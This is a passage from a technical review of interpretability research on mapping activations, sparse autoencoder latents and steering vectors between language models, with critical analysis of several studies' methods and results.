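A Procrustes fit restricts P to rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. In its usual form, it requires both activations to have the same number of entries. Peter Schönemann published the exact solution in 1966:

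1. Subtract each model's average activation.
2. For every coordinate of A and every coordinate of B, average the product of the two over all tokens. These averages form the cross-covariance matrix.
3. Use the SVD to write this matrix as a set of paired directions, each pair with its own strength.
4. Choose the rotation or reflection that carries each source direction to its partner, ignoring the strengths.

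The strengths in step 3 rank the pairs by how much the two models' activations vary together along them. The finished map loses this ranking because all its singular values are 1. Any set of perpendicular source directions, paired with the directions the map sends them to, is an equally valid decomposition. For example, a 90-degree rotation of the plane sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the matrix gives no basis for ranking one pair above the other.

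A dictionary can supply the missing axes, which need not be perpendicular. If model A's dictionary has a latent for Korean text, we can find where the map sends that latent's direction, regardless of its place in the SVD.

### Carrying a latent from one model to the other

A latent's encoder and decoder directions are transferred between models by different maps. When latent i has strength cᵢ, it adds cᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction of x, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. The A-to-B map P turns this contribution into cᵢPdᵢ, so the latent's decoder direction in B is Pdᵢ.

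The encoder direction eᵢ reads an activation of A. To use it in B, we first have to estimate x from y, which requires the B-to-A map:

eᵢ · (Qy + q) = (Qᵀeᵢ) · y + eᵢ · q

The latent's encoder direction in B is therefore Qᵀeᵢ, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. The last term is a constant that is added to the latent's offset.

If P is a rotation and Q is its exact inverse, Qᵀ equals P, so P maps both the encoder and decoder directions correctly. For other maps, the choice between P and Qᵀ matters. Suppose P doubles the first coordinate and Q halves it. A latent with decoder direction (1, 1) and encoder direction (0.5, 0.5) has an alignment score (the dot product of the two) of 1. In B, its decoder direction is (2, 1) and its encoder direction is (0.25, 0.5), so the score is still 1. Mapping the encoder direction with P instead would give (1, 0.5) and a score of 2.5, so the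 latent would respond to its own direction 2.5 times as strongly as it should.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used this reasoning to transfer a whole autoencoder. Write A's autoencoder as cᵢ = S(eᵢ · x + sᵢ) and x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where S is the sparsity rule. (If the encoder subtracts a bias first, as in Bricken and colleagues' version, the offsets can absorb it.) Now take an activation y from B, map it down to A, encode and decode it there, and map the reconstruction back up:

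- strengths: cᵢ = S((Qᵀeᵢ) · y + sᵢ + eᵢ · q)
- reconstruction: ŷ = (Pb + p) + c₁Pd₁ + c₂Pd₂ + …

These formulas have the same form as the original ones, so the three steps combine into a single autoencoder for B, with encoder directions Qᵀeᵢ, offsets sᵢ + eᵢ · q, decoder directions Pdᵢ and bias Pb + p. The matrices P and Q change the directions, while p and q change only the offsets and the bias. This holds for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU because the sparsity rule receives the same numbers as it would after an explicit mapping to A.

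### A table of latents

If B already has a dictionary of its own, we can measure how A's latents connect to B's latents. Carry each of A's decoder directions into B and take its dot product with each of B's encoder directions:

tⱼᵢ = eⱼᴮ · Pdᵢᴬ

The superscripts show which dictionary a direction belongs to. The entry tⱼᵢ is how much B's latent j rises, before its sparsity rule applies, when A's latent i increases by one unit. The offset p does not appear, because it shifts every prediction equally.

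Take a dictionary for A with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the map be the rotation by 90 degrees. It carries the two directions to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose B's dictionary consists of exactly these two directions, with encoders tied to decoders. The table is then

| | A's latent 1 | A's latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's latent 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B's latent 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The table has off-diagonal entries of 0.6 even though the map is perfect and the two dictionaries match perfectly. These entries come from the overlap between the two directions within each dictionary, since (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) is also 0.6. They don't show that the map connects different features.

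Using encoder directions that differ from the decoder directions can remove this overlap. In A, the encoder directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each have a dot product of 1 with their own latent's decoder direction and 0 with the other's. Rotated into B, they become (0.75, 1) and (−1.25, 0), and the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same map can therefore give different tables, depending on the encoder directions.

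A useful baseline is the table of dot products within B's dictionary, eⱼᴮ · dₖᴮ. If the map sends A's latent i exactly to B's latent k, column i of the cross-model table equals column k of the baseline, including the entries for B's other latents that overlap with k. Differences between the columns suggest that the map is poor or that the dictionaries divide the features differently. For example, a single base64 latent in A could have several large entries if B's dictionary splits that feature across several latents.

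The table also leaves out thresholds. If B's second latent has an offset of −0.7, it stays off when A's first latent has strength 1, because the value of 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.7. At strength 2 the value is 1.2, so the latent turns on. The table doesn't record how often two latents are active on the same tokens either, so it can supplement a comparison of their activity but not replace it.

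### Maps between small and large models

Chen and colleagues fitted maps for three pairs of models, each pair from one family with a shared tokenizer. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and used a measure of linear correlation to choose the most similar layer in the larger one. The matched layers were 3 and 4 for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 6 and 10 for GPT-2 small and medium, and 20 and 33 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

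They trained the maps in both directions together on activations from 180,000 samples of OpenWebText. The loss was the sum of the two predictions' squared errors and a penalty on each round trip that failed to return the original activation. The penalty counteracts the shrinkage described above and improved the predictions.

To test a map, the researchers ran one model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activations, and let the other model finish the computation. The table gives the resulting next-token losses. Model A is the smaller model, and the percentages are relative to the model that finishes the computation.

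| Models (A, B) | A alone | B alone | Mapped up, B finishes | Mapped down, A finishes | Up and back down, A finishes | Down and back up, B finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) | 2.53 | 2.66 |

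In every pair, mapping from the smaller model to the larger one worsens text prediction more than mapping in the other direction, though the difference is small for GPT-2. The smaller model's early layers may not have computed everything that the larger model's later layers use, and an affine map cannot add the missing information. In the Pythia and Gemma pairs, the A-to-B hybrid predicts text worse than either model does alone. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as supporting a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share many features but not all.

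Activations have 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M, so the A-to-B map's outputs, apart from the fixed offset, all lie in a 512-dimensional part of B's space. The transferred encoder directions are also confined to a 512-dimensional part, so a transferred autoencoder cannot detect a feature of B that lies entirely outside it, however many latents the autoencoder has.

Transferred autoencoders did much worse than the originals. The next table compares the two, each tested on its own model without further training. Unexplained variance is 1 minus explained variance, and the loss increases come from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions. The last column, calculated from the previous table, gives the loss increase in B from mapping its activations to A and back with no autoencoder.

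| Models | Unexplained variance, original in A | Unexplained variance, transferred to B | Loss increase, original | Loss increase, transferred | Loss increase, round trip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

For Gemma, the share of variance that the autoencoder failed to explain doubled, from 0.21 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues suggest that the limit on dimensions partly explains this. That limit can explain very little of the damage to GPT-2's predictions, because the round trip passes through the same limited space and raises the loss by only 0.04. The original autoencoder raises the loss by 0.08 in its own model, but the transferred one raises it by 0.96. B's activations, once mapped down, may carry information in directions that A's own activations seldom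 use. The map back up could still recover this information, but A's dictionary would discard it. This additional problem seems small for Gemma, where the separate increases in loss from the round trip and the original autoencoder add up to 0.80, close to the 0.85 observed.

### Starting from a transferred dictionary

A transferred autoencoder can be a good starting point for training even if it performs poorly at first. Chen and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, some from random weights and others from the autoencoder transferred from Pythia-70M. Training from the transferred autoencoder took 30% to 50% less compute to reach about 90% explained variance, including the compute used to fit the maps. Its latents also changed direction less during training, which suggests that many of them began close to useful directions.

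The saving depends on already having a trained autoencoder for the small model. The researchers estimate that training it takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large model's autoencoder and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the maps. Half of the large model's figure is 6 × 10¹⁶, so training the small autoencoder only to speed up the large one would take more computation than it saves. The estimates also exclude the computation needed to run the language models and collect their activations.

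With small dictionaries, fitting the maps takes more compute than it saves. An autoencoder initialized from transferred weights also starts with the original's dead latents, and the researchers had turned off the additional loss that might have revived them. Rough curves fitted to the results show loss falling slightly more slowly with compute from transferred weights than from random ones, so the advantage may shrink in longer runs.

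### Which features the maps carry well

The rules for latents also apply to linear probes and steering vectors, which need only one direction each. Using a probe from model A on model B requires the B-to-A map because the probe takes an activation as input, while a steering vector from A requires the A-to-B map because it is added to B's activations. Averaged over eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70M's activations were about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M's activations.

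Steering was less consistent. Chen and colleagues computed vectors meant to make the Gemma models answer in another language and tested them on 163 prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the model's own German vector produced German answers 85% of the time, and the one transferred from Gemma-2-2B did so 83% of the time. For Greek, the rates were 87% and 4%. For French, they were 9% and 69%, so the larger model's own vectors were sometimes a weak baseline.

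Languages that were more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. This may be because the maps had too few examples of the others to learn from, though the researchers did not test this. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly between the chat versions of the models. The researchers suspected a similar cause, since the maps had never been fitted on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

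Another experiment compared how structural and semantic latents transferred between the two models. A language model rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their content, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". The researchers classed latents active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. They then multiplied each latent's strength by its logit weight for the next token, much as Bricken and colleagues had, and correlated the results in the two models. Structural latents in GPT-2 transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A map's average quality can therefore obscure large differences between latents.

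A high correlation does not prove that a latent does the same thing in both models. One latent in GPT-2 small affected how much an attention head attended to the first token. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head and the opposite effect on another.

### Rotations between random seeds

Two models with the same design but different random starting weights have activations of the same length, so a Procrustes fit can relate them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested such fits on nine versions of Pythia-70M and on a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets. McCann is an independent researcher and did the study alone.

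McCann trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of one Pythia model and applied it unchanged to the others. Early in the network it sometimes worked moderately well, but from the third layer onward the average explained variance was negative, so the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation on a batch of activations, used it to rotate another model's activations into the first model's coordinates, and applied the autoencoder again. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

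The failure is unsurprising, since the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning and each training run can settle on different ones. The recovery is more informative, because a rotation can't stretch or shrink any direction to improve the fit. But good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features match. In the bracket model, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same average and covariance as the model's activations. For the rotated activations, it explained only slightly more, 97.6% to 99.0%. A rotation could achieve much of this by matching the overall shape of the two sets of activations, without matching individual features.

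A stricter test was whether each latent was active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. Even after rotation, only 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5.

McCann also claims that the rotations are indistinguishable from ones drawn uniformly at random. The evidence is partly their distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

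‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of a random rotation nearly cancel, so the distance should be close to √(2 × 512) = 32. The average over the Pythia pairs was 31.99. The eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle as they would be for random rotations.

These tests cannot establish that the rotations are random. A matrix that shifts every coordinate one place, moving the last to the first, is highly structured, but its distance from the identity is exactly √(2d) and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle. McCann ruled out matrices that only reorder the coordinates, but other structured rotations could pass the same tests. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a shorter account of the work, McCann lists the claim that the rotations are random as one of the two that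 most need scrutiny. The transfer results depend only on the weaker conclusion that the two models' coordinates are unrelated.

McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but McCann's experiments used only unrotated vectors, so whether rotation works is still unknown. On Pythia, the unrotated vectors changed the second model's predictions more than the first's, which McCann calls inverted transfer. McCann measured the change with KL divergence, which gives its size but not whether it was in the intended direction.

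### Why the decoder directions matched

McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and compared the decoder directions without any rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93. This would be hard to explain if the models' coordinates were unrelated.

If a random rotation relates the two models, a feature's direction in one should have an absolute cosine similarity of around 0.04 with its direction in the other. Chance matches do not account for the gap, because each autoencoder had 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.16.

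A decoder reconstructs activations in its own model's coordinates, so if those coordinates are rotated, decoder directions that represent the same features must rotate too. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders take their input from a rotated frame.

More likely, the autoencoders started from the same random weights and did not move far from them. This is a conjecture, because neither of McCann's accounts describes how the autoencoders were initialized. The small amount of data makes it plausible. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia autoencoders on 65,536 activations (256 sequences of 256 tokens), or 16 per latent, while Cunningham and colleagues used at least 5 million. Dead latents would also keep their starting decoder directions, so if two autoencoders had the same starting weights, latents that were dead in both would match perfectly.

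In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents matched between two autoencoders trained on the same model with different starting weights. A 99% match between different models would therefore be remarkable unless something other than the activations had made the decoders similar. Retraining one of McCann's autoencoders from a different random seed would test whether the matches came from the starting weights. A drop in similarity to about 0.16 would mean that they did.

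McCann presents decoder similarity as the standard evidence that models share features and cites Bricken and colleagues among others, but Bricken and colleagues matched latents between models by activity. The doubtful decoder result doesn't affect the test in which reconstruction failed and then recovered, because that test used a single autoencoder throughout.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned models

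A model trained further from existing weights starts with its parent's coordinates, so the map between the two models should start close to the identity. McCann cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that residual stream autoencoders transfer between base models and their chat versions with only light fine-tuning.

Shared coordinates can still diverge if training continues long enough. McCann compared Pythia-70M after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps. At layer 3, applying an autoencoder from one checkpoint to the other gave an explained variance of −0.86. A rotation raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the autoencoder on its own checkpoint.

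The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, the average cosine similarity between a coordinate axis and its rotated version was 0.72, compared with about zero between seeds. So an autoencoder can fail completely even when the axes still point in broadly similar directions. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann advises against taking it seriously without further study. Still, it suggests checking how far fine-tuning has moved a model before reusing its old dictionary.

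### What a rotation leaves over

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) examined the error of Procrustes fits in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on a single language. The models have different vocabularies, so the researchers could not match individual tokens. Instead, they averaged the activations over each sentence, giving later tokens more weight. They then fitted maps on roughly 5,000 pairs of translated sentences per language pair, holding back a fifth for testing.

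An affine map had a mean squared error of 0.439 at the final layer, compared with 0.689 for a rotation. But the rotation was better at finding translations. The closest vector in the other language to a mapped sentence was the right translation 88.7% of the time with the rotation and 81.4% with the affine map. A small neural network did no better than the affine map on either measure.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that rotations do better because they preserve angles, which the search depends on. An affine map can lower the error without finding more shared structure. For example, if one coordinate from each model has variance 1 and the two have correlation ρ, using one unchanged to predict the other, as a rotation does, gives an average squared error of 2 − 2ρ. Multiplying it by the best slope first gives 1 − ρ². If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the errors are 2 and 1, and the affine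 map's error is lower only because it always predicts the average.

The researchers then examined the rotation's error at layer 8, using English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Of the 768 dimensions, the target activations effectively occupied 43 to 67 and the errors 147 to 246. Between 88% and 93% of the squared error lay outside the ten directions in which the target activations were strongest, and around 70% lay outside the strongest 50. The rotation thus matches the strongest directions fairly well, and its errors are spread thinly over many weaker ones.

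Overall, those errors were 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Zhou and colleagues point out that such errors need not matter if the model makes little use of the directions they lie in, but they did not test what those directions do. Rare features contribute little to the variance, so the rotation could map many of a dictionary's latents badly without much effect on the total error. Sentence averages may hide such features further, and the study trained no autoencoders that could have revealed them.

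The rotation did carry some specific facts. The researchers took the English model's activation for a country's name, rotated it, and patched it into the German model as it processed a sentence about another country's capital. This made the first country's capital more likely in 85% of cases. Patching in the German model's own activation for the country did so in 98% of cases, and random activations did so in about half. The researchers patched a range of layers and chose its starting point to suit the method. With a fixed starting point, the rotation succeeded in 80% of cases. Any rise in the capital's probability counted as a success, even if the German model still gave its original answer a higher probability.

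## Whether sparse features make the map cleaner

The maps in the previous section connect one model's activations to another's, and dictionaries only help to describe the result. Researchers can also build a dictionary into the map by replacing the activations at either end with latent strengths. Whether this makes the map cleaner depends on which of four things "cleaner" means:

1. Each latent in the source model maps mainly to one latent in the target model.
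2. The map predicts the target model's activations more accurately on new text.
3. A direction carried through the map has the intended effect on the target model's output.
4. The pairing of latents stays the same when researchers retrain the dictionaries and refit the map.

A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if model B's dictionary splits one of A's latents into several, the map may predict B's activations well even though no single latent in B corresponds to the one in A.

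### What each end of the map shows

With latents at the source end, the map is

y ≈ m₀ + c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + …

where cᵢ is the strength of A's latent i and mᵢ is the direction that this latent writes in B. With latents at the target end, it is

cⱼᴮ ≈ S(rⱼ · x + kⱼ)

where S is the sparsity rule of B's dictionary, kⱼ is an offset, and rⱼ is the direction that the map reads in A to predict B's latent j. A sparse source therefore gives a list of what each latent writes, and a sparse target gives a list of what the map reads. The first test needs a dictionary at both ends.

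One natural score for this test is the largest squared entry in the column for A's latent i, as a share of the sum of squared entries in that column of the previous section's table. But many small overlaps can make this score low even when the match is perfect. Suppose B's dictionary has 16,384 latents in 3,584 dimensions, and their encoder directions have length 1 and are otherwise random. Each unrelated latent adds 1/3,584 to the sum on average, and together they add about 4.6. A latent with a perfect partner, whose entry is 1, would score only about 18%. The score therefore needs the same baseline as the table, which is the overlaps within B's own dictionary.

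Using sparse latents is also different from making the map's matrix sparse. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) used a penalty to make maps between 20 pairs of language models rely on only a few coordinates of the source activation. On one test set, these maps explained 1.4% of the variance on average. This is little evidence about features, because a map between two models with identical features but rotated coordinates would usually need every coordinate too. A penalty that was too strong would also give a result near zero.

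### The argument for a sparse source

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect latents at the source end to help. They assume that models trained on the same data share a set of features, which each model stores in its own directions. If both models use the same features at the same strengths on a token, then, apart from constant offsets,

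x = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … and y = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + …

B's activation is then a linear function of the strengths, so a map from the strengths only has to supply the directions b₁, b₂ and so on. A map from x also has to recover the strengths, and may lose information in doing so.

Suppose A stores Korean text, citations and HTTP requests in a plane, 120 degrees apart, as in the triangle example, and B stores them in three perpendicular directions. For Korean text alone, x is (1, 0) and y is (1, 0, 0). If the features are equally common and rarely overlap, the best linear map from x, without an offset, predicts (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with a squared error of 1/3. An encoder with a ReLU computes the code (1, 0, 0) from the same x, and a map from this code predicts y exactly. When Korean text and a citation occur together, the encoder recovers only half of each feature's strength, but the squared error is 0.5,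 compared with 1.33 for the linear map from x.

The autoencoder computes its code from x, so the code cannot contain information that x lacks. The code's advantage in this example comes from the ReLU, which removes interference that no linear map can remove. Some other nonlinear layer might also remove it without finding any interpretable features.

The advantage also disappears if B stores the three features in a plane at the same angles. The ordinary map is then a rotation and predicts y perfectly. Using the code can only add error, because the encoder sometimes gets the strengths wrong. A sparse source should therefore improve prediction most when features interfere more in the source model than in the target, as they might when the source is the smaller model.

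### From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B

Bello and colleagues tested the argument at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted one map from the smaller model's Gemma Scope latents to the larger model's activations, and another from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. Each used 10 million tokens of the Pile, with a tenth held back for validation. The map from latents had a validation loss of 5.437, about 8% lower than the 5.935 for the map from activations.

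The sparse map predicts better, but the comparison is uneven. The sparse map has 16,384 latents as inputs and about 59 million weights, while the ordinary map has 2,304 inputs and about 8 million weights. The ordinary map also lacks the encoder's nonlinear step. A fairer control would use 16,384 latents with random encoder directions and the same average number active. If that control predicted as well, the autoencoder's learned features would not explain the improvement.

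To test the effect on output, the researchers chose latents in Gemma-2-2B for three concepts: writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They sent each latent's code through the sparse map and used the result to steer Gemma-2-9B. In one example, steering with a transferred vector changed a continuation about a new religion into one about a dog-catcher and a puppy's obedience trial. They report that vectors from the sparse map steered more effectively than those from the ordinary map.

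Three concepts are too few to establish a general advantage. To compare only the maps, the ordinary map should also receive the same latent's decoder direction, but the paper describes that map's input only as a "source hidden state". The paper's general formula for mapping a steering vector also adds the map's offset, which should cancel out because a steering vector is a difference between activations. The two maps have different offsets, so if the researchers used this formula here, some of the difference in steering could come from the offsets.

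Only the source end of the map was sparse, so the experiment does not show whether a latent in the smaller model corresponds to a single latent in the larger model. The researchers also did not retrain the dictionary.

### How well ordinary maps steer

A linear map can transfer steering vectors between models without any sparse code. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between the vectors that two models use to score 100,000 possible next tokens, rather than between their activations. They report that this map transfers steering vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy between models of different sizes in the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families.

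Bello and colleagues also tested their ordinary map on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. They steered Gemma-2-9B with its own vectors and with vectors carried over from Gemma-2-2B, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. The two sets of preferences had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the task. These high correlations do not show that either kind of vector worked, because the same model answered the same questions both times, and the correlation would be 1 with no steering at all.

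Other results are less favorable to affine maps. Oozeer and colleagues (*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, 2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors between models. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group found mixed or negative results for affine maps, although they fitted the maps on the same data they used to derive the vectors. If affine maps do miss something, a nonlinear encoder at the source end could capture it, but an affine map's failure is not evidence that sparse features would fix the problem.

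### Lining up two dictionaries

If both models store the same features and a linear map connects their activations, the same map should carry one model's decoder directions to the other's. Bello and colleagues tested this on the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They stacked each model's 16,384 decoder directions as the rows of a matrix and fitted the linear map that best turned the 9B model's rows into the 2B model's. The remaining error, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries, was about 114. They call this small and report much larger errors for random matrices.

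The result looks no better than chance once we allow for the lengths of the rows. If every decoder direction has length 1, the 2B matrix has a total squared length of 16,384. A fit with 3,584 inputs can match about 3,584 of that even if the two dictionaries are unrelated, which leaves an error of √12,800, or about 113. Random matrices with longer rows would give much larger errors. Rows with standard normal entries, for example, would have a length of about 48.

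Latents also have no fixed order, so the rows need pairing first. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for several pairs of models with shared tokenizers:

1. Match each latent with the most correlated latent in the other dictionary, as Bricken and colleagues did.
2. Drop pairs whose top tokens are mostly punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that share none of their top five tokens.
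3. Drop pairs in which several latents have the same partner.
4. Compare the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, then shuffle the pairs to get a baseline.

The comparison uses two scores. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations of these that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between latents, so it is high when latents far apart in one dictionary have partners far apart in the other.

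Comparing layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B gave an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though its shuffled baseline was close to zero. These scores would fit a linear relationship that stretches some directions and shrinks others, which can lower RSA without lowering SVCCA. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model did not score significantly above chance.

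Lan and colleagues also scored groups of latents whose top tokens belonged to one category. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Scores for shuffled pairs are in parentheses.

| Category | Pythia: latent pairs | Pythia: SVCCA | Gemma: latent pairs | Gemma: SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
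| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

Every group scored higher than the shuffled pairs at the 5% significance level, except countries in the Gemma models. Smaller groups get higher scores by chance, so the 0.83 for emotions is not necessarily stronger evidence than the 0.65 for calendar terms.

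This is the best evidence that a linear map could send many of one dictionary's latents to their partners in another. But Lan and colleagues did not fit such a map to the activations, check whether it sends a latent mainly to its partner, or use it for steering. They also did not compare the scores with those for dense directions, such as principal components.

### Shared neighbors

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared sparse codes with the activations they came from. They ran 24 language, text-embedding, image and image-text models, each with up to 4 billion parameters, on captioned photographs. For the language models, they averaged the middle layer's activations over each caption. They then trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents on each set of vectors and removed latents active on more than 10% or less than 0.001%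 of the items.

Researchers compared pairs of models by drawing 1,000 items, finding each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model, and counting how many neighbors the two lists shared. For most pairs, the lists overlapped more when they came from sparse codes. The advantage was clearest between models of different modalities, such as a text model and an image model. The exceptions were few and weak, and most were between models of the same modality. The evidence for an advantage is therefore less consistent for a map between two language models, since they share a modality.

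Part of the advantage may come from centering the activations rather than from sparsity. Subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling the result made the neighbor lists of every pair of models more similar, without any dictionary. Many autoencoders subtract a bias close to this average before encoding, so the fairest comparison is between sparse codes and centered activations.

A second experiment tested whether the sparse codes of two models were independent. The researchers found the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total correlation, then shuffled one model's items and searched for the best pairing again. The real correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled ones. Repeating the search on shuffled data is a sound way to account for chance matches. But independence is easy to reject, because the two models only need to respond to some of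 the same properties of a photograph. The number of standard deviations also measures how certain the difference is rather than how large it is.

Neither experiment fits a map, so neither directly tests any of the four meanings of "cleaner". Two codes could give every item the same neighbors even if no latent in one had a one-to-one match in the other.

### Explaining Qwen latents through Gemma

An informal experiment in 2026 used written explanations to check whether latents keep their meaning when a map carries them to another model. An independent researcher used two language models trained to describe activations in words, one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one for Gemma-3-27B. The researcher fitted a linear map between Qwen's and Gemma's activations on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, with a fifth held back for testing, then mapped 45 decoder directions from a Qwen dictionary into Gemma's space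 and used the Gemma describer to explain them.

The researcher embedded the descriptions as vectors and compared each Gemma description with the Qwen tool's descriptions. Cosine similarity was on average 0.16 higher when the two described the same latent than when they described different ones. This gap rose to 0.21 when the researcher mixed each direction with a typical Gemma activation. Some meanings drifted; for example, a latent for food and recipes became one for preparing mushrooms.

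The map took dense activations as input and produced dense activations as output, because the dictionary only supplied the directions to carry. Some latents kept roughly the same meaning under this ordinary map, even between model families. But the experiment included no mean-difference vectors or probes for the same concepts, so we can't tell from it whether latents keep their meaning better than other directions do. The researcher also did not test the effect on Gemma's output, and a description in words is only indirect evidence of that effect.

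### How matching can inflate agreement

If researchers pair latents by how similar their activity is and then report that similarity, the pairing alone can produce agreement. The problem is worst for latents that are rarely active. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. Suppose a latent is active on two of them, and the other dictionary has 16,384 latents that are each active on two tokens at random. On average, about three of these will share a token with the first latent, and sharing one token gives a correlation of about 0.5. The first latent would therefore have a 95% chance of matching at least one unrelated latent this well.

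This objection applies less to Lan and colleagues' main scores, because they paired latents by activity but compared them by decoder direction. Accidental pairs would tend to lower SVCCA. In some layers, pairs with a moderately high average correlation of 0.6 had an SVCCA of only 0.03, so correlated activity does not guarantee similar decoder directions.

Requiring paired latents to share a top token could still raise the score. Lee and colleagues found that models in the same family usually arrange their token embeddings in similar ways, so latents tied to the same tokens might line up even if the models had learned little else in common. But this cannot easily explain the highest score, which came from the Gemma 2 models, because they were an exception to that pattern.

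Frequent tokens could also inflate agreement, since any average over ordinary text gives them the most weight. In the dictionary comparison they lowered it instead, since dropping pairs for punctuation, spaces and padding raised the scores. But Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more on common words than on rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, even when they used only single-token words or only one part of speech. A test on ordinary text may therefore overstate how well two models agree on the rare features that large dictionaries are supposed to find.

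The result also depends on which latents are counted. After filtering, Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for two versions of Llama 3, so the SVCCA of 0.70 describes the latents they kept, not the whole dictionary. It is a related mistake to compare strengths only where both latents are active. Suppose two latents are each active on 100 tokens, and their strengths agree perfectly on the 20 tokens they share. Their correlation is 1 on those 20 tokens but only about 0.2 over all the text. Ognev and colleagues therefore include zero activations in the comparison.

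A map between latents can look accurate because it leaves out whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. If B's dictionary explains 80% of the variance in B's activations and the map predicts 90% of the variance in the dictionary's reconstructions, the map explains only about 72% of the variance in the activations.

### After retraining

The fourth test is the hardest for a sparse map to pass. With enough data, the best affine map between two sets of activations is unique, so refitting it on similar text should give nearly the same map. A map between latents also depends on two dictionaries, which vary between training runs. In GPT-2, about 75% of latents reappeared after retraining. If that rate held for both dictionaries, and the two were independent, about 56% of latent pairs would reappear after both were retrained.

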